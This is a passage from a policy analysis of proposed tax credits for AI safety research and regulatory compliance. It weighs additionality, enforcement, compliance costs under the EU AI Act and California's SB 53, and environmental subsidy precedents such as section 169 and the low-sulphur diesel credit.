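Frontier developers are extremely research-intensive, and the biggest are very large. On this evidence, they belong near the top of the table, where the credit adds little research even if only voluntary work qualifies. The effect may be larger than this suggests, for two reasons. Appelt and colleagues found especially strong effects among young firms, which often struggle to raise money, and some frontier developers are young. More importantly, a safety research credit would make safety research cheaper relative to other research. A developer could respond by moving engineers from capabilities to safety without spending more on research overall, and that shift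 wouldn't show up in the general studies.

A company could also respond by relabeling other spending as safety research. Rao and Simcoe describe a study of a large Chinese research subsidy, which estimated that about a quarter of reported research was relabeled spending. They think this is near the upper limit for countries with weaker incentives and better auditing. But product work may be unusually easy to relabel as safety research, because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

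Some of the extra spending might also go to higher salaries. If few people can do the research, companies with more money may bid up the pay of the same researchers. Rao and Simcoe raise this possibility for scientists and engineers in general, and it seems at least as likely for AI safety researchers.

The size of the credit is another reason the American estimates may not apply. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the existing American research credit is worth only 8.2% on an additional dollar of research, well below its headline rates. A full 25% credit would be about three times as large. Unless the credit is refundable, a developer with no profits would also get nothing from it in the year it does the research.

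For the largest developers, an elasticity below 1 seems more likely than one of 2 or more. An elasticity that low makes any safety research credit harder to justify, and makes it more important not to spend a third of the money on work that would happen anyway.

### Companies that would otherwise break the law

The argument so far assumes that companies obey the law, as does Tsoy's model, which treats enforcement as perfect. Real enforcement can be very poor. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) cites a 1979 report by the US General Accounting Office, which estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources officially listed as complying with air pollution limits were actually complying.

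Heyes sets out the standard economic model of such companies. A company complies only if doing so costs no more than the penalty it expects for not complying, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose the required work costs a developer $40 million, and it thinks breaking the law would carry a 40% chance of costing it $80 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Its expected loss is $32 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so it breaks the law. A 25% credit cuts the cost of complying to $30 million, so the developer does the work. The public gets $40 million of safety work for $10 million, or $4 per public dollar, which is five times the return on voluntary research in the worked example.

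The government can't pay only the companies that would otherwise break the law. Suppose ten developers each face $40 million of required work, and nine would have complied without the credit. The credit costs $100 million across all ten but adds only the tenth developer's $40 million of work, or $0.40 per dollar of credit. To match the $0.80 from voluntary research, the credit would have to cause two of the ten to comply.

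Regulators could also get the reluctant developer to comply by increasing the chance of a penalty from 40% to 50%, which would raise its expected loss to $40 million. The government would have to pay for more inspectors, but it wouldn't pay each developer $10 million a year.

In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that penalties are better than rewards in simple settings, where compliance costs everyone about the same and lawmakers know what they want, because a big enough threat makes everyone comply and then nobody has to carry it out. In an earlier article, *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (2010), they argue that a government can reuse a threat that worked, while it has to pay for a new reward each time someone complies.

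EU fines are large enough to make a credit seem unnecessary. A developer with $50 billion in revenue faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, so it should be willing to spend $40 million on compliance if it sees a 2.7% chance of paying the maximum. In California, if the same developer feared only a single $1 million fine, a credit would have to cover $39 million of the $40 million to make compliance as cheap as the fine, so a 25% credit would be far too small. Developers also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but if compliance is poor, the obvious remedy is a bigger fine.

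Raising penalties may not be possible. California's legislators have already cut SB 53's maximum penalty to placate opponents, and AI companies would be less likely to oppose a credit. Penalties are also limited because, as Heyes notes, a company can't pay more than it has, and some large corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

Companies can also fight penalties, and the case for subsidies is strongest when they do. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which a company can dump waste legally or illegally and spend money contesting any case against it. In the model, making legal disposal cheaper always reduces illegal dumping, but raising the fine might not, because the company may spend more on lawyers instead of cleaning up. AI companies could plausibly do the same, since OpenAI has already disputed what its own safety framework meant.

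Other models also complicate the case for penalties:

- Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, cites work by Harford showing that subsidies for pollution control equipment can be efficient when enforcement costs enough.
- Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, qualify the standard view that bigger expected penalties mean more compliance, once companies can leave the regulated activity and enforcers make mistakes.
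- Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model AI teams that can go faster by skipping precautions. Punishing unsafe teams can make them behave, but it can also hold back innovation too much. In several scenarios, rewarding safe teams speeds them up and keeps them safe. The rewards and punishments come from rival teams, though, so the model says little about how a government should use them.

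Cost probably doesn't explain the breaches alleged so far. Publishing the risk assessments that OpenAI allegedly left out would have cost almost nothing, so a 25% discount wouldn't have changed that decision. The argument that a credit would improve compliance is stronger for expensive duties, such as repeated testing by outside experts, but regulators have little public evidence about whether companies skimp on those.

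A credit also needs its own enforcement. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that one attraction of rewards over penalties is that someone who isn't checked escapes a penalty but doesn't receive a reward. Tax credits don't work quite like this, because companies claim them on their own returns and the tax authority audits only some of those. A developer that would fake compliance to avoid a fine might also fake it to collect a credit.

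### Better tests than the law requires

A law can require a test without specifying how good it must be. Suppose a more thorough version of the $1 million biological weapons test, with more biologists and more time, would cost $1.6 million, and the developer values the additional information at $500,000. Without a credit, the developer won't pay the additional $600,000. With a 25% credit, the upgrade costs it $450,000, so it buys the better test.

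The credit on the whole test costs $400,000 and leads to $600,000 of extra testing, or $1.50 per public dollar, much more than the $0.52 in the worked example. The extra testing might also be what legislators wanted. But all of the incentive comes from the discount on the extra $600,000. A credit for that part alone would cost $150,000 and produce $4 of extra testing per public dollar.

It is hard to tell where the legal minimum ends. The EU's AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, but no regulator has published a price for that. In California, the minimum depends on the developer's own framework. If the tax authority can't separate the required $1 million of a test's cost from the extra $600,000, it may have to credit the whole test or none of it. This difficulty is probably the best argument for letting some required work qualify.

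Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, point out that a factory with a legal limit on its emissions has no reason to go below the limit, however cheap that would be. They see merit in combining the limit with a charge on the remaining emissions, so that companies have a reason to keep reducing them. A tax credit for safety work beyond the legal minimum would similarly give AI companies a reason to do more than the law requires.

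De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue more generally that rewards can work better than penalties when lawmakers don't know what to ask of each person, because penalties then tend to punish people who couldn't have complied. Patents are one of their examples, since no legislature could order a particular person to invent something. AI safety testing is partly like this, since a legislature can't require a test for loss of control that nobody has developed yet.

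Unlike a patent, which rewards success, a tax credit rewards spending. A developer would get the same 25% for an expensive test that finds nothing useful as for one that reveals a serious danger. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report weren't mainly about how much Anthropic had spent. If the methods are inadequate, running more of the same tests won't help much, and the money would do more good in voluntary research on better methods. The quality argument is therefore strongest for tests that experts already know how to improve, such as weapons tests with too few specialists.

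### Tight budgets

Paying for required work could also help indirectly, by giving the developer money for other safety work. Suppose a safety team with a fixed budget must spend $40 million to comply with a new law, and may have to cancel voluntary research as a result. If the company gave the team the $10 million credit, some of that research could go ahead.

In the worked example, a developer that put all $10 million of the relief into voluntary research would do $25 million of extra research instead of $15 million. The credit would cost $31.25 million, because the additional research would earn the credit too. The return would be $0.80 of extra research per public dollar, the same as when only voluntary research qualifies. If the developer put only half of the relief into voluntary research, the return would fall to $0.67.

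A developer seems to have little reason to use all of the money this way. A company that can raise money easily should already be funding every project it considers worthwhile, and a cheque for past compliance doesn't make another project more attractive. One that can't will spend the cheque on whatever it most wants to do next. If it spends 20 times as much on capabilities as on safety, which is near the low end of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range, less than $500,000 of the $10 million would go to safety research.

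More spending on capabilities could make a disaster more likely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. In the model, more capable systems can be harder to make safe. If this effect is strong enough, cheaper computing power raises the risk of disaster because developers' progress on performance outpaces their progress on safety. When safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, this happens if a 1% gain in performance undoes more than 1% of safety.

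Unlike cheaper computing power, tax relief doesn't change the price of the next chip, so the result matters mainly for a developer so short of cash that it would use the relief to buy chips it couldn't otherwise afford. In the model, where safety and performance trade off strongly, a subsidy that helps such a developer catch up with a stronger rival encourages both to cut corners. A subsidy large enough to put one developer out of its rivals' reach would have the opposite effect, but nobody is proposing a safety research credit that large.

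### Drawing in more of the risky activity

Environmental economists worry that paying companies to clean up can increase total pollution. In principle, charging a factory $100 per ton emitted or paying it $100 per ton avoided gives it the same reason to cut emissions. But the payment raises the factory's profits, while the charge lowers them. Oates and Baumol say that in a competitive industry, payments therefore lead to more firms, more output and lower prices in the long run than charges do. Even if each firm pollutes less, the industry as a whole may pollute more, possibly more than if the government had done nothing.

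Kohn explains the mechanism in a simple case where the only way to cut emissions is to produce less. The subsidy leads each factory to shrink, but it also makes factories profitable, so new ones open until the profits are gone. By then, prices are lower, and total output and emissions are higher than before the subsidy. Emissions may instead fall if companies can install cleaner technology, if smaller factories pollute less per unit, or if the new factories drive up the cost of scarce managers.

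Baumol and Oates developed the argument in their textbook, *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. In the chapter *Taxes versus subsidies* (Baumol and Oates, 1988), they illustrate the moral objection by comparing a polluter who asks for help with clean-up costs to a robber who asks his victims to finance his going straight. They concede that some polluters have a better case, such as a factory built far from any town before houses went up around it.

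Even a well-chosen legal minimum can let too many firms into an industry. Spulber (1985) showed this for emission standards set for each firm, where the extra firms push up total pollution. Too many firms enter because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes. A credit for meeting the standard would make entry even more attractive.

The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose a start-up expects to earn $3.5 million from a new system before paying for $4 million of required work, so it stays out of the market. A 25% credit would cut the cost of that work to $3 million, and the start-up would go ahead. The system would undergo all the legally required tests, but tests don't remove every risk, and the system wouldn't exist without the credit.

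A credit for required work is in one respect worse than a subsidy for cutting emissions, which at least makes each factory cleaner. If developers already obey the law, the credit doesn't make any individual model safer, so no safety gain offsets the risk from additional models.

For frontier developers, though, the effect is probably negligible. The $10 million in the worked example is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 2% for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. The cost of chips and the shortage of people who can train frontier models keep other companies from competing, and a discount on compliance changes neither. The cost of required work also doesn't rise much with each additional customer, so the credit gives developers little reason to cut prices and sell more. It could slightly encourage them to release models more often, since each release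 needs its own tests and reports, but those cost far less than training a frontier model.

Smaller companies are more likely to respond to a credit for required work, because compliance can take up more of their budget. SB 53 requires little of developers below its revenue threshold, so a credit for complying with it would give them little. A credit would be more useful for the EU's high-risk rules, which apply to small makers of products like hiring software. In Tsoy's model, strict safety rules may lead businesses to give up on using AI models, while subsidies raise both their safety investment and their profits. A credit that offset the cost of the rules would therefore bring some of those businesses back.

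Whether new companies entering the market is bad depends on what they sell. Another hiring tool might discriminate against applicants, but it is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and it might be better than existing tools. The entry effect is therefore likely to be largest where each new product poses the least catastrophic risk. It gives us reason to expect that a credit for required work would lead to more AI products, but only weak reason to expect more disasters.

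## How heavy is the compliance burden, and does it justify a subsidy?

A small European company that builds a high-risk AI system could spend several percent of its revenue on compliance in the first year. For a developer the size of OpenAI or Google, the paperwork SB 53 requires probably costs far less than 0.1% of revenue. Both figures are estimates, because nobody appears to have published a measured cost for either kind of company. If they are roughly right, the small company has a reasonable case for getting help, but a tax credit is a poor way to provide that help.

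### The case for relief

Legally required safety work brings in little money. A customer might pay more for hiring software that picks better candidates, but probably not for the technical file that the law requires. Much of the cost is also fixed, so a compliance officer's salary is a much heavier burden for a company with 20 employees than for one with 2,000.

European industry groups make this argument most forcefully. The German AI Association (2026) said that the EU's implementation of the AI Act had placed "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and smaller companies. The European Commission largely agrees, and accepts in its proposal to amend the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that compliance weighs more on small firms and on "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the usual size limit for a small or medium-sized business. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European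 Parliament, cited a warning in the Commission's background study that upfront costs could keep small firms out of the market. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that several scholars also fear the Act will slow the use of AI.

In California, the objections came from groups that represent much larger companies. In a joint letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said SB 53 would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments unnecessary and complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The quoted extract includes no figure for the costs.

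The trade groups also complained about rivals that escape the rules, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a developer below SB 53's revenue threshold can build a powerful model. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a subsidy would leave DeepSeek as lightly regulated as before. The groups' own solution was to regulate models according to the risk they pose. The problem is also smaller in Europe, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there.

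Another argument for a subsidy is that the public should pay because it benefits from the information. California's expert working group on frontier AI said that developers know the most about their models' risks and that policymakers need this knowledge. But the group also compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Few people would think taxpayers should have paid a quarter of the tobacco companies' disclosure costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposing view that "companies must bear the costs of regulation".

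### Costs for a small provider

The most detailed estimate comes from the background study that Voss cited, the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote it for the Commission, which later proposed the AI Act. They imagined a system that cost €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks that five planned requirements would involve. They then estimated the hours using the German statistics office's standard tables, priced each hour at €32, and added outside data, services and extra staff.

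The total compliance cost was €29,277 per system, or 17% of the development cost. The biggest item was making the system robust and accurate, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Documentation and record-keeping cost only €4,390. A competent developer would do some of this work anyway, so the study reduced its estimate of the extra cost in 2025 by about 36%, to €18,629.

A quality management system costs much more. It is the set of procedures a company follows when it designs, tests and updates its products. The study estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get a first product through it, plus €71,400 a year. Most of these figures came from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who based them on EU rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 workshop respondents found them the most realistic estimates.

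For a company with 50 employees, the study put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000. Outside auditors account for roughly €60,000 to €88,000 of this. Under the Act as passed, most providers of stand-alone systems can check their own compliance, so their cost would be about €156,000 to €231,000.

A company that already has a quality management system would pay much less. The study gives a range of €159,000 to €202,000, but this includes €62,400 for an employee to run the system, which such a company would normally already be paying, according to the study. Excluding the cost of the employee and the outside auditors, the range is about €37,000 to €52,000.

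The estimates could also be too low. Most experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was unrealistic for AI staff. Doubling that rate would add €62,400 a year for the compliance employee alone. The study also left out the cost of legal advice, which small companies often have to buy from outside firms, and sales lost while a product waits for approval.

### A misleading €31 billion

Others soon used the study's figures to produce much more alarming ones. Portfolio Adviser quoted Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, as saying the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion by 2025. He also said it would cut profits by 40% at a business with €10 million in turnover that used a high-risk system.

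CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. The law's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. CEPS also said the think tank had ignored the work companies would do without the law. The study's high estimates for 2021 to 2025, including certification, add up to about €4.4 billion, or one-seventh of the think tank's figure.

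The think tank's estimate for small businesses, up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, was closer. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was the highest possible cost for a company with 100 employees building a quality management system from scratch. But the study's top estimate for a company with 50 employees was €319,000, so the think tank's figure was too high by only about a quarter.

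The remaining disagreement was over whether to count the quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defends including it, while Commission staff call this misleading because most companies making AI systems already have one. But the law requires one, and according to the study itself, small companies are less likely to have it. For a start-up without one, Mueller's approach seems more accurate.

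### The Commission's savings estimate

The Commission estimated that its 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows where the money would come from:

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
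| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68 million to €204 million | Compliance costs 34% more without standards |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | Public authorities need 62 fewer staff |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| Drop registration for some exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

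At least half of the estimated savings come from the duty to train staff. The Commission had little evidence for the €1,000 figure. It chose that figure after a survey in which 36% of respondents put the annual cost between €0 and €10,000. The 34% comes from the same survey and describes what companies expected to pay, since nobody had yet complied with the high-risk rules.

Others have used these numbers carelessly. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to measures such as simpler technical documentation, but the Commission expected simpler documentation to save only €2.5 million. The German AI Association cited savings of up to €5 billion as evidence of the "genuine scale of the problem" with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Digital Package*, that figure covers simpler rules on data, cybersecurity and AI together. It includes about €1.5 billion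 from changes to the rules on switching cloud providers.

The estimate also leaves out costs. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) notes that companies that had already prepared for the old rules might have to pay again to adapt. Dropping registration would save a company €100 but could make it harder for regulators to find risky systems.

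Legislators then changed the proposal. Cooley reports that they kept registration in a simpler form and softened the training duty without removing its substance. The Commission's figures therefore don't describe the savings from the law that passed in 2026.

### Costs for a frontier developer

The evidence on frontier developers is even weaker. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used leading language models to estimate, from a draft of the RAISE Act, how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The draft included outside audits, which made it more demanding than SB 53 in that respect.

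Language models are a strange source for compliance costs because they have no records of what companies actually spent. Rinehart had also used them in an earlier post, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, where they predicted much higher costs than official sources did. He took this as a sign that governments underestimate the costs, but the models could equally be overestimating them. Rinehart calls compliance cost estimates notoriously unreliable, and treats the wide range for the RAISE Act as a sign of how uncertain the costs are.

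Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of the scale. If each hour costs $200, which allows for expensive lawyers and engineers, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. This probably covers paperwork better than large testing programmes. In the previous section's example, a developer spent $40 million a year on required work, including tests. Both figures appear below, alongside those for a European company with 50 employees and €5 million in revenue. Its costs are the study's €29,277 for one system plus the cost of quality management without outside auditors.

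| Company | Annual revenue | First-year cost | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small EU provider, new quality management system | €5 million | €185,000 to €260,000 | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| Small EU provider, existing system | €5 million | €66,000 to €81,000 | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Developer at SB 53's threshold, Rinehart's hours | $500 million | $214,000 to $562,000 | 0.04% to 0.11% |
| Developer at SB 53's threshold, $40 million of required work | $500 million | $40 million | 8% |
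| Largest developers, $40 million of required work | $50 billion | $40 million | 0.08% |

The small provider's burden would fall after the first year. Running the new quality management system would cost about €62,400 a year, or 1.2% of revenue.

The 8% figure shows how much the burden depends on which costs we count. If the law forced a developer at the threshold to start a $40 million testing programme, that developer could face a heavier burden than the small provider, but SB 53 probably doesn't do that. For a developer that was already testing its models, the law's extra cost is probably much closer to Rinehart's figure.

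These shares don't show who ends up paying. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that most studies overlook how much of the direct cost companies pass on to consumers. If every maker of hiring software faces similar costs, they can probably all charge employers more. A small company competing with larger ones would find this harder because its costs per customer are higher.

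A heavy compliance burden doesn't always justify a subsidy. If hiring software is profitable only when nobody checks whether it works, it probably shouldn't be on the market. The case for help is stronger when a good product fails because the same paperwork costs a small company far more per sale than a large one. Relief should then mainly reduce those fixed costs, and companies should still pay to make their products safe.

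### Who would receive the credit

The American proposals would mostly not help the companies with the heaviest burden. They would create a federal credit aimed at frontier developers, and a start-up in Berlin that owes no American tax could not use it. European companies pay corporate tax to national governments, so up to 27 countries would have to create their own credits.

Even a well-targeted credit could fail to help a start-up when it most needs the money. Suppose a small provider spends €200,000 on required work and earns a non-refundable 25% credit of €50,000. If it makes a loss that year, it receives nothing that year. If the law lets it save the credit and it starts paying enough tax five years later, the €50,000 is worth about €31,000 in today's money at a 10% discount rate, or nothing if the company goes bankrupt first.

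A large developer that spent all its revenue on chips and research would get no immediate help either, but it could probably raise money to cover its compliance costs, whereas the start-up might have to abandon its product.

Making the credit refundable, so that the start-up received cash, would solve only part of this problem. The company would normally have to pay its staff and advisers first, then wait until it filed its tax return. It would also have to keep records showing which costs qualified, adding to the paperwork it was already struggling with.

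A refundable credit would also pay much more to large loss-making developers than to small providers. At 25%, the developer with $40 million of required work would receive $10 million, about as much as 200 small providers spending €200,000 each would receive combined, ignoring the exchange rate. A government worried about small companies could cap the credit, but it would then be running a small-business grant through the tax system.

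### Other ways to help

Legislators can exempt small companies or give them lighter duties. California did this when it raised SB 53's proposed revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An exemption costs the government almost nothing and helps companies whether or not they make a profit. But a small developer with a dangerous model also escapes most of the rules, as the trade groups complained.

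Delaying a deadline helps more when companies don't yet know what compliance involves. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules should spare some firms from building a system around guesses and rebuilding it when the technical standards are published. But it also delays the protection the rules are meant to provide.

Simplified documents help more permanently, but only modestly. The Commission expected them to save each small mid-cap €2,000, which is 25% of the roughly €8,000 it attributed to documentation and providing information. A 25% credit on a new quality management system would be worth far more. The Commission also proposed letting about 7,000 more small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. This could save them much more than shorter documents would, but the Commission didn't estimate the savings.

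Governments could reduce the fees for outside checks. Renda and colleagues assumed that assessors would charge €300 to €400 an hour, so a discount could help a small manufacturer that needs one considerably. There is a precedent in medicine. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its money from company fees, but in 2021 it expected about €55 million from the EU, partly to support smaller businesses. Lower fees would do little for most makers of AI hiring or credit-scoring software, because they can do the required check themselves.

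Regulatory sandboxes offer advice as well as relief. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision and can find out early whether its approach will comply. Each EU country must have at least one operating by August 2027, and the AI Office will run another that gives priority to start-ups and smaller companies. Commission staff estimated that the AI Office would need only three full-time employees for its sandbox, so that sandbox may not be able to help many firms.

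Publicly funded test facilities seem the most promising option for expensive tests. In the product safety examples that Renda and colleagues examined, testing cost from €100 to €1 million, and they noted that small companies often lack their own equipment. Participants in their workshop mentioned that Singapore subsidises testing for small firms. If 50 companies each needed a €1 million facility for a few days a year, a 25% credit would cost the public €12.5 million in total and leave each company a €750,000 bill. One shared facility would cost €1 million plus running costs, and loss-making companies could use it too.

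A shared laboratory works only when companies need similar tests, and a frontier developer may not want to send it an unreleased model. California has a related plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. SB 53 requires a consortium to design it and report by January 2027, but the work depends on funding from the legislature.

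## What happened when governments paid for compliance with environmental law?

For more than half a century, the United States has helped companies and cities pay to comply with environmental laws, through faster tax write-offs, tax credits and grants. The most expensive tax break, a credit for blending ethanol into gasoline, cost over $5 billion a year and probably did little once the law required the blending. Federal grants for sewage plants have a better record, although much of the money seems to have replaced what cities would have spent themselves.

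### Two kinds of compliance credit

In environmental policy, "credit" can mean two different things. One is tax relief for the cost of obeying a rule. If a refinery spends $40 million on equipment that a pollution rule requires, and the government takes $10 million off its tax bill, taxpayers have paid a quarter of the cost of compliance.

The other is a tradable credit, which a company earns by doing more than the rule requires. Under the federal renewable fuel mandate, for example, a company that uses more ethanol than it has to can sell the surplus as credits to a company that has used too little. The seller earns nothing for the gallons the law required, and another company pays for the rest. Carbon offset rules work similarly when they refuse credit for cuts the law already requires.

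Tradable credits don't necessarily increase the total amount of work. Suppose two companies must each use 100 million gallons of ethanol. If one uses 120 million and sells the other credits for the extra 20 million, the other can stop at 80 million, and the total is still 200 million. The benefit is that the company with lower costs does more of the work.

The proposed safety research credit is a form of tax relief, so its closest precedents are the programmes that paid compliance costs. A trading scheme would also need a unit of measurement, like the gallon, and nobody has one for AI safety.

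### Faster write-offs for pollution equipment

Section 169 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress enacted in 1969, lets a company deduct the cost of certified pollution control equipment over 60 months instead of the equipment's working life. The company deducts the same total either way but gets the tax savings sooner. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Five-Year Amortization of Pollution Control Facilities* likens the benefit to an interest-free loan.

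Suppose a factory bought a $1 million smoke filter with a 15-year life in the early 1970s, when the federal corporate rate was 48%. The deductions would save it $480,000 in tax. At a 10% discount rate, those savings are worth about $243,000 if the factory spreads the deductions evenly over 15 years and $364,000 if it spreads them over five. The five-year write-off is worth up to $121,000, or 12% of the price. But companies could already use somewhat faster methods than equal annual deductions, and the gain over one of those is only about $68,000.

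The same 1969 law repealed a 7% tax credit for industrial investment, which would have been worth $70,000 on this filter. So the write-off roughly made up for the credit companies had just lost on pollution equipment. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tax incentives and the environment* (1971) gives the write-off a larger role, as an economic incentive in a field where Congress had overwhelmingly preferred regulation.

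Equipment that the law requires can qualify under Section 169. A state agency has to certify that the company installed the equipment "in conformity with the State program or requirements" for controlling pollution. A federal agency then has to certify that the equipment complies with federal regulations and furthers federal pollution policy.

Congress did exclude from certification any part of the equipment's cost that a factory can recover by selling the waste it captures. This is a sensible test of additionality, because the factory would have had a good reason to spend that money anyway. But a legal requirement also gives a factory a good reason to buy equipment, and Congress treated that requirement as a qualification for the certificate.

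In 1971, the tax lawyers Paul McDaniel and Alan Kaplinsky used section 169 as a case study in "tax expenditures", then a fairly new term for government spending through tax breaks. Few legislators would design a grant that worked like this write-off, which gave nothing to a factory making a loss, however badly it polluted, and gave the most to companies with the highest tax rates. A non-refundable safety research credit would also give nothing to companies making a loss.

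The write-off also favoured some ways of cutting pollution over others. It covers only tangible property that officials can identify as a treatment facility. In 1976, Congress extended it to equipment that prevents pollution from forming, but ruled out anything that significantly changes the manufacturing process, increases output or lowers operating costs. A factory could therefore use the write-off for a filter on its chimney, but probably not for a new process that produced less smoke. An AI credit that covered only clearly separate safety work could have the same flaw, favouring a filter on a model's answers over a training method that made the model safer to begin with.

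Congress meant the section 169 write-off to be temporary, covering only equipment that companies put into service by the end of 1974. It extended the deadline by a year, and then the Tax Reform Act of 1976 made the write-off permanent, according to federal certification guidelines republished by CustomsMobile. In 2005, Congress extended the write-off to new air pollution control equipment at coal-fired power plants, including plants too recent to qualify under the old rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its AI credit to expire after ten years, but the history of section 169 suggests that an expiry date may not last.

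Nobody appears to have measured how much pollution the write-off prevented. It could have helped companies short of cash install equipment sooner, but where states enforced their rules, companies would have installed most of the equipment anyway.

### Small refiners and low-sulphur diesel

The closest match to a credit for required AI safety work is a tax credit that Congress created in 2004 for small oil refiners. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to remove nearly all the sulphur from diesel for trucks and cars. The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for production of low sulfur diesel fuel* let a small refiner claim five cents for every gallon of diesel it produced with no more than 15 parts per million of sulphur.

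Refiners earned the credit by making clean fuel, but the total for each refinery couldn't exceed 25% of what the refiner spent on complying with the EPA rule. If compliance cost $40 million, the refiner would reach its $10 million limit after 200 million gallons, which a refinery making 10,000 barrels of diesel a day would produce in about 16 months. Further gallons would earn nothing. In effect, Congress paid a quarter of the compliance cost, and the refinery's output determined how quickly the refiner received the money.

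A companion measure, section 179B of the Internal Revenue Code, let the same refiners deduct the other 75% of their capital costs immediately. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, this saved the refiner in the example another $10.5 million up front, although it could have claimed those deductions over later years anyway. The two measures covered separate parts of the cost, so a refiner couldn't take both a credit and a deduction for the same dollar. If Congress applied that rule to the $1 million biological weapons test from earlier, the public would bear about 41% of the cost instead of 46%.

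Both measures were for refiners that had no more than 1,500 refinery workers and produced an average of no more than 205,000 barrels a day in 2002. The benefits shrank gradually above 155,000 barrels, so a refiner just over that level did not lose the whole credit. A refiner at 180,000 barrels, for example, could claim a credit of up to 12.5% of its costs.

The official case for the tax relief was about keeping small refiners in business and fuel prices down, and had little to do with making diesel cleaner. In *Sections 504 and 505 of the Energy Tax Savings Act of 2002* (2002), a letter to the Senate majority leader, the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, argued that the sulphur rules would hit 20 small refiners hard because they had less fuel over which to spread the costs, less bargaining power with suppliers and worse access to capital than multinational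 competitors. The EPA had already given these refiners extra time, but the office wanted tax relief as well.

Congress's tax analysts estimated that an earlier version of the relief would cost $57 million over ten years, or less than $3 million per refiner. The SBA Office of Advocacy compared this with a possible $51 billion cost to consumers if Congress did nothing. But that figure assumes that all the small refiners, with about 5% of the market, would leave and that nobody would replace their output. The office calculated that losing 5% of supply would raise prices by 10% "in the long run", but by then other refiners would have had time to expand. The relief may still have been worth $57 million, but the $51 billion estimate is weak evidence that it was.

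The argument for keeping small refiners open is at least coherent, because a refiner could avoid the rule by closing or selling its fuel for other uses. A small maker of AI hiring software has a similar choice. It would make no sense for OpenAI or Google to leave the market to avoid a few million dollars of testing.

Some of the diesel tax relief can't have changed much, because it paid for spending that refiners had already made. Congress passed the relief in October 2004 but covered costs from January 2003. A refiner might have gone ahead in 2003 because the proposal was already public and it expected Congress to act, but a refiner that was only following the EPA's rules got the same credit.

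To keep the credit, a refiner needed a certificate that its spending would result in compliance. The IRS didn't explain how to apply for one until *Rev. Proc. 2007-69* (2007), about a year after most refiners had to start making the new diesel. The IRS had to consult the EPA and decide within 60 days whether the costs were necessary for compliance. If the IRS didn't reply in time, the refiner could presume that it had its certificate.

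No published study seems to have tested whether the relief kept any refinery open. Refiners earned the credit only for fuel that met the standard, which is better than paying for effort alone, but the EPA rule already required them to meet it.

### The ethanol credit

The ethanol credit is the clearest example of a subsidy that outlasted the problem it was meant to solve. Congress introduced tax incentives for blending ethanol into gasoline in 1978. In 2005, it required the country to use a rising amount of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, and in 2007 it raised the amounts sharply. But it kept paying the tax credit, which by 2010 was worth 45 cents per gallon of ethanol blended.

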